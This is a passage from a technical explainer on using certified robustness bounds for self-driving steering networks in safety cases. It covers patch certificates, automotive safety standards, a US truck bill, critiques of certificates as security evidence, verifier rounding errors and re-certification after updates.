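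A verifier could bound the steering angle over blends of two images, one with the patch and one without. This would cover that patch at different strengths but not a pattern an attacker designs later.

Patch certificates cover any pattern within a limited area, which Zhou and colleagues define as a single square of a given size anywhere in the image. Many certified defences run the network several times, each time with a mask over a different part of the image. The masks are large and numerous enough that at least one hides the entire patch, and the image under that mask is the same as it would be without the patch. If a classifier gives the same label to an unaltered image with any two of the masks applied, the defence provably recovers that label after a patch attack.

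MRCert extends the guarantee to images that may already contain a patch when they reach the network, as a camera image on the road might. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on images with 16-pixel patches, while the leading alternative failed completely.

MRCert certifies labels, not steering angles, but part of its masking argument also applies to numbers. If an image contains at most one patch, at least one masked output is unaffected by it, and that output must lie between the smallest and largest masked outputs. If the outputs run from 4° to 7°, any angle in that range is within 3° of an unaffected output, whatever the attacker printed. If they run from −20° to 7°, the wide range is a warning, but it can't be used to tell which angle is right. The unaffected output may also be inaccurate, because it comes from a partly hidden image.

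The size limit is harder to meet in a moving car. With the 100-pixel focal length from the earlier camera example, a patch 1 m wide spans 10 pixels at a distance of 10 m and 20 pixels at 5 m. It no longer fits in a 16-pixel region once the car is within about 6 m. A repainted lane marking can stretch across much of the lower half of the image, and a mask large enough to hide it would also hide most of the road.

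## Where a certified steering bound fits in a safety case

To use a certified steering bound in a safety case, a manufacturer has to connect it to a claim about a car on a road. Several standards describe how to argue that a self-driving car is safe, and some lawmakers want to make safety cases compulsory. None of these standards or proposed laws appears to require a formal proof about a neural network, so the manufacturer has to explain what a proof contributes.

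### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sorts vehicle hazards by cause. Its standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a memory fault that corrupts a camera image. The part on software covers design, verification and testing but leaves out nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. If a steering network lets the car drift at dusk while the hardware and code all work as designed, the problem falls outside ISO 26262.

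ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, fills that gap. It covers hazards that arise because a working system's specification or performance isn't good enough, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. Pixel-noise certificates cross that boundary, because a 2/255 box contains both ordinary sensor noise and patterns that only an attacker would create. A developer can use the same certificate against both, but in separate arguments. The one about noise needs camera measurements, and the one about attackers needs reasons to believe that they can't change the image by more than 2/255.

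ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed product or process requirements, so developers build an assurance argument for their own project. The document covers categories of evidence, quantitative targets and confidence in software tools, and an annex gives an example argument. It concentrates on machine learning in general, and ISO notes that it doesn't go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

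ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete driving systems and monitoring them after release. It applies to level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and level 4, where the car needs no such help within its operational design domain (ODD). One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human supervisor, is the most explicit about safety cases. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), says it requires a safety argument and also covers testing, data integrity and the qualification of software tools. "We're standardizing the safety case," the standard's lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, adding that it doesn't standardise the product.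 The scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, includes the effects of biased training or test data and of inaccurate simulation models. Simulation accuracy matters for steering because much of the evidence on driving comes from the CARLA simulator.

### Safety cases in law

The draft United Nations regulations on automated driving, since approved, required manufacturers to submit a safety case, as mentioned earlier.

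In the United States, a similar requirement for trucks is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill that has not become law. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. Despite the title, the full House had not voted on it. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to show, through a documented safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

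Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* lists what the safety case would have to contain, including the main hardware and software, the ODD, the engineering methodology and a cybersecurity plan. The requirement would apply mainly to vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so it would exclude most robotaxis. Manufacturers would certify their own compliance, and Sidley points out that it is unclear how regulators would judge whether a safety case is good enough. A regulator without specialists in neural network verification might struggle to tell a strong certificate from a weak one.

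The bill's prospects are uncertain. The full House had neither debated it nor voted on it by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress, according to Transportation for America's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters would have to introduce it again in January. But Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the committee, has said he won't start from scratch. Wilson also reports that safety advocates oppose the bill, saying it would speed up the release of untested vehicles. The Department of Transportation has its own plans for driverless-truck regulations, according to Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

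Some companies build safety cases voluntarily. The delivery company Gatik calls UL 4600 the foundation of its safety case framework, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard. No company appears to have published a safety case that relies on a certified steering bound.

### An existing argument pattern

The closest published pattern is in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), which describes a software toolbox for driving networks. The paper presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The diagram also records the assumptions behind each step.

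The top claim is that the network functions correctly, assuming no hardware or software faults. It breaks down by stage of development into claims about data preparation, training, testing and operation. Formal verification appears under testing, alongside ordinary accuracy measurements and tests with haze and noise. It supports the claim that the network meets a specification, assuming engineers can write that specification mathematically.

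Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a network that selects the vehicle for a cruise-control system to follow. The network receives up to ten detected vehicles and outputs the number of one of them, or "none". If the camera has detected only eight vehicles, the network should never choose number 9 or 10. The verifier searches for an input that breaks this rule. The rule needs no tolerance, since choosing a vehicle that doesn't exist is always wrong. A certified steering interval could take the same place in the diagram, but only after someone works out how much steering error is acceptable.

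The team reports that a proprietary version of the toolbox helped improve a level 3 highway system at Audi. They don't say which results Audi used or whether any were proofs. Their argument also covers only the network, but a claim about staying in lane has to include the car.

### From a lane-keeping claim to a certificate

Consider a car that drives itself on dry city streets by day, at up to 20 mph, in lanes 3.5 m wide. The top claim is that it stays in its lane under these conditions. A developer could divide this into four smaller claims:

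- With undisturbed camera images, the network keeps the car within 0.40 m of the lane centre.
- Camera noise changes the steering by no more than a fixed budget.
- A steering error within the budget doesn't use up the remaining space in the lane.
- The steering motor, the planner and the other parts that affect the car's path don't push it out of the lane.

For a car that may already be 0.40 m off centre, the vehicle calculation described earlier allows a steering error of up to about a third of a degree at the road wheels, or 5° at the steering wheel with a 15:1 steering ratio.

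A certified interval can support the claim about camera noise. The developer lets every pixel value change by up to 1/255 and computes an interval for each test frame. If the network predicts 6° on the undisturbed frame and the interval runs from 3° to 9.5°, the farther end is 3.5° from that prediction and the frame passes.

The published results for a full-size steering network show roughly how hard this test is, assuming the angles are steering-wheel angles. PRIMA's intervals at 1/255 average 5.30° wide, so the average distance from the prediction to the farther end is between 2.65° and 5.30°. Many frames would probably pass, but we can't tell from an average whether all of them would. At 2/255 the average distance is at least 8.5°, well over the budget. At 20 m/s (45 mph) the budget falls to 1°, and even the 1/255 intervals are too wide on average.

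Even if every frame passes, the argument depends on assumptions that the verifier can't check:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation set contains the real disturbances | A hot camera is noisier than the one in the laboratory | Noise measurements across temperatures and exposure settings |
| The test frames represent the ODD | The recordings contain no streets with tram tracks | Frames from new drives, including ones the network steered |
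| The targets are correct | Labellers marked the lane centre too far right | Independent labels and driving tests against measured lane positions |
| The car runs the network that was verified | Engineers compressed it for the car's computer | Verification of the compressed network |
| The vehicle responds as expected | Worn tyres or a slow steering motor | Track tests with deliberate steering errors |

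If an assessor is 95% sure of each of these five assumptions and considers them independent, the chance that all five hold is about 77%, however certain the proof is. Once a certificate exists, better camera measurements or track tests may therefore strengthen the safety case more than a better verifier would.

The first assumption translates into a noise limit for the camera engineers. If the noise in each of the 39,600 values is independent and follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be at most about 0.2 brightness levels for 98% of frames to fit inside the 1/255 box. Shrinking the picture makes this limit easier to meet. Reducing a 640×280 crop to 200×66 combines about 14 original pixels into each new one. If the software averages them all, the noise falls by a factor of 3.7, so the camera itself can have a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels. Averaging protects much less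 against glare or compression errors, because these affect neighbouring pixels together.

The test frames need both variety and realistic proportions. To measure variety, Cheng and colleagues label each image by weather, time of day, lane, road curvature and surface. These categories produce 72 combinations. Forty categories with two options each would produce about a trillion, so the researchers count pairs of labels instead, such as "rain and left bend". The example has 57 pairs, and six photographs cover 32 of them. The toolbox then suggests adding a photograph of a dry right-hand bend, taken from the inner lane on a cloudy night, which would cover seven more.

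This is a practical way to find gaps, but a single photograph covers a pair, so full coverage doesn't show how often the network fails in rain. It can also miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a wet left bend at night. Estimating failure rates requires a random sample of driving and the statistical methods described earlier.

Incorrect labels can't make the certificate in this example false, because it bounds deviation from the network's own prediction. But a network trained on labels that are consistently 20 cm too far right will drive 20 cm too far right, and its error on recorded frames will look small. Only the driving tests that support the claim about undisturbed driving can reveal this, and only if they use independently measured lane positions.

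A track test can check the vehicle's response fairly directly. Engineers can add 5° to the steering command, hold it for the time assumed in the budget, and measure how far the car moves before it recovers. They should repeat this with different loads and tyres. The test also measures the effect of delays in the steering motor, which the simple vehicle formula leaves out.

### Uses during development

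A certified bound can be useful to developers even when the safety case has gaps. After retraining a network, they can recompute the intervals on a fixed set of frames. If 3 frames in 1,000 exceeded the budget before and 40 do now, the network has changed in a way that MAE might not reveal. The cause could be looser bounds rather than worse steering, so it makes sense to run an attack on those 40 frames next. An attack that pushes the steering past the budget confirms the problem.

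Comparing network designs by their certified bounds requires care because extra layers make the bounds looser. A deep network can have wider intervals than a shallow one even if noise affects both equally. The comparison is fairest when the architecture, verifier and perturbation set are the same.

Sorting frames by interval width is a quick way to find fragile ones. The widest intervals may come from one underpass or from low contrast at dusk. Developers can then collect more training data in those conditions or exclude them from the ODD.

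The bounds can also help set the alarm threshold of a safety monitor. Suppose an independent lane-keeping system normally agrees with the network to within 2°, and noise within the certified range can move the network's output by up to 3°. A monitor that raises an alarm when the two differ by more than 5° won't react to this noise alone on the covered frames, as long as the noise doesn't affect the other system. A lower threshold might cause false alarms, while a much higher one would delay the response to real faults.

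If an interval is too wide, the car can slow down, because the steering budget in the vehicle formula is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. If noise on a street can cause an error of 10° instead of 5°, the car would have to slow from 20 mph to 14 mph, assuming that the error takes equally long to correct.

None of these uses covers scenes missing from the test set. A certificate for thousands of ordinary streets gives no guarantee for a scene with an overturned lorry or a temporary lane around roadworks. For these, Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that records which of the network's units are active on the training images and issues a warning when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern. This can flag an unusual scene, but it doesn't determine the correct steering angle.

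Steering can also be stable while taking the car along the wrong path. If a network follows old lane markings into a closed road, a certificate may prove that it will still do so under noise. In a car where a planner chooses the path and a separate controller steers, the planner could choose a path through a parked van while the steering stays within its bounds.

A steering bound can't be converted into a crash rate. The US truck bill would require a comparison with human drivers, which depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how other road users behave. The bound contributes to that comparison only by making one cause of lane departures less likely.

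### Whether certificates make networks secure

Andrew Cullen and colleagues make the most direct criticism of certificates as security evidence in their 2025 paper *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They write mainly about classifiers, and their central point is that a certificate doesn't show whether an image has already been attacked. If an attacker has changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", the wrong label can also have a certificate, which then shows how large a further change would be needed to alter it.

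The same can happen with steering. Suppose the correct angle is 0°, and a sticker on the road makes the network output 20°. A verifier that starts from the image with the sticker may prove that pixel noise can't move the output by more than 1°, even though the output is already 20° wrong.

The problem is smaller if the attacker can't exceed the certified limit. Suppose the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 1/255. The original image then lies within 1/255 of the attacked one, so a certificate around the attacked image covers the original too. If the certificate allows a change of 5°, the attack has moved the steering by at most 5°, although the car still can't tell whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues accept the equivalent point for classifiers, that the label stays the same if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. The disagreement is therefore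 mostly about whether a defender can know that the attacker will stay within it. An engineer can measure a camera's ordinary sensor noise, but there is usually nothing comparable to measure for an attacker.

An attacker can also choose changes limited by a different measure of distance, and *Position* includes a formula for how much protection a certificate gives in that case. A 2/255 box contains some images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.56, but the certificate guarantees protection only up to an ℓ2 distance of 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker can put the whole change into a single value. Changing one value by 3/255 barely alters the picture but moves it outside the box. Such a small change is unlikely to affect the steering much, though the certificate doesn't prove that.

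Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by showing them where an attack can't succeed. They recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model. But a safety case is more convincing if outsiders can examine it. A manufacturer could show the frame-by-frame intervals to a regulator and publish only their distribution. This would hide which streets the network is most fragile on, although an attacker with a copy of the network could compute the intervals anyway.

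More broadly, Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" creates a false sense of security. An organisation might drop other protections because it believes the certificate covers them. *Position* answers two objections. The first is that any proven improvement is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues agree, but think that presenting certificates as guarantees will probably lead to complacency and "security theatre". The second is that today's certificates are for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that people without this knowledge also make decisions based on the results, so researchers should explain the limits clearly.

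Whether certificates make people complacent is an empirical question. The paper calls for research on this but presents no study of how engineers or managers respond to certificates. A well-written safety case reduces the risk of complacency, because the perturbation set and the assumptions must appear next to the result. A company can call a car's steering "certified" in a sales brochure without stating either.

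Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable and actionable information. For steering, even a missing certificate is doubtful evidence, because an incomplete verifier can fail to certify a frame where the network is stable.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. Verifiers are complicated software, and 3% of their verdicts were wrong in the benchmark on rounding errors mentioned earlier.

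Rounding errors arise because computers store a limited number of digits, and they depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on the verifier's computer and in the car.

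For a typical steering network, these differences are probably small. Adding 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 100° in the final layer, the error there is at most about 0.006°. Errors from earlier layers add to this, but they would have to grow a great deal to matter against a 5° budget. The differences matter more when a bound is only just inside the limit, or when someone has deliberately built a network to exploit rounding.

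A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by adding an allowance for rounding in the car's computations. This makes the intervals slightly wider.

Compressing the network usually changes its outputs more than 32-bit rounding does. To save time and memory, engineers often convert the weights to 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, this can change each one by up to 0.004, about 130,000 times the largest rounding error for such a weight in the 32-bit format. A certificate for the original network doesn't apply to the compressed one. Comparing the two on test images is useful but leaves other images unchecked. It is safer to verify the compressed network itself, including the steps that crop and resize the image.

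Ordinary programming errors can be harder to find. Developers can run some simple checks:

- The interval must contain the network's output on the undisturbed frame.
- It must also contain every output that an attack finds within the perturbation set.
- If two verifiers return intervals for the same frame, the intervals must overlap.

If one verifier returns 2° to 5° and another returns 6° to 9°, at least one of them is wrong. Passing these checks doesn't prove a verifier is correct, because two programs can contain the same mistake or use the same faulty library. A stronger method is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check each step. The smaller program is easier to inspect, but engineers still have to make sure it checks the right network and property.

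Cullen and colleagues write that certification software is still at an early stage of technical readiness. They recommend learning from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to published statistics. When researchers in that field began building software for real use, they found attacks that exploited rounding errors. The field now has a shared open-source project, OpenDP, with a strict process for checking both code and proofs. Neural network verification would benefit from something similar, especially if regulators start to rely on its results.

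### Certifying again after an update

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so if a manufacturer retrains the network, even to fix its steering at a single junction, the old intervals no longer apply. The new network may also be much easier or harder to certify, since networks that differ only in their random seed can have very different certified scores.

The steering networks in this field are small enough that repeating the computation is manageable. GPUPoly takes 1.55 seconds per frame for changes of 1/255, so 20,000 frames would take less than nine hours. PRIMA would need about five weeks for the same frames. A developer could therefore run GPUPoly on every release and use PRIMA only for frames that narrowly fail.

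The verifier can reuse some of its earlier work after a network is retrained. If retraining changes only the last few layers, the verifier can keep its bounds for the earlier ones. If the whole network has changed slightly, it can bound the difference between the old and new outputs. Suppose the old interval is 3° to 9.5°, and the verifier proves that the two networks never differ by more than 0.4° on the same perturbation set. The new network's output then stays between 2.6° and 9.9° on that set. Bounding the difference saves time only if it is easier than bounding the new network directly, which is likely after a small adjustment but unlikely after training from scratch.

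As explained earlier, the fixed test frames also become less useful as they influence the network's development. The team can avoid this by keeping a separate set out of development, but has to replace that set once its results start to influence their decisions.

Changes outside the network affect other parts of the argument:

| Change | Effect on the certificate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
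| New weights or compression | No longer applies | Certificates and driving tests |
| New camera or windscreen | Still true for the old images | Noise measurements, test frames, certificates and driving tests |
| New image-resizing software | No longer applies if resizing was part of the proof; otherwise true only for the old images | Noise measurements, certificates and driving tests |
| Higher speed limit | Still true, but the budget shrinks | Budget, comparison with the certified intervals, track tests and driving tests |
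| Different tyres or steering ratio | Still true, but the budget may change | Track tests, budget and driving tests |

ISO/PAS 8800 already covers this kind of maintenance, with sections on retraining and renewed approval and on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. The periodic check matters even if nobody changes the software, because cameras age and roads change. A fleet operator could estimate each camera's noise from images taken while the car is parked, then compare it with the limit in the safety case. If a camera's noise rose from 0.7 to 1.5 levels, the car would need a new camera or a certificate for a larger perturbation set.
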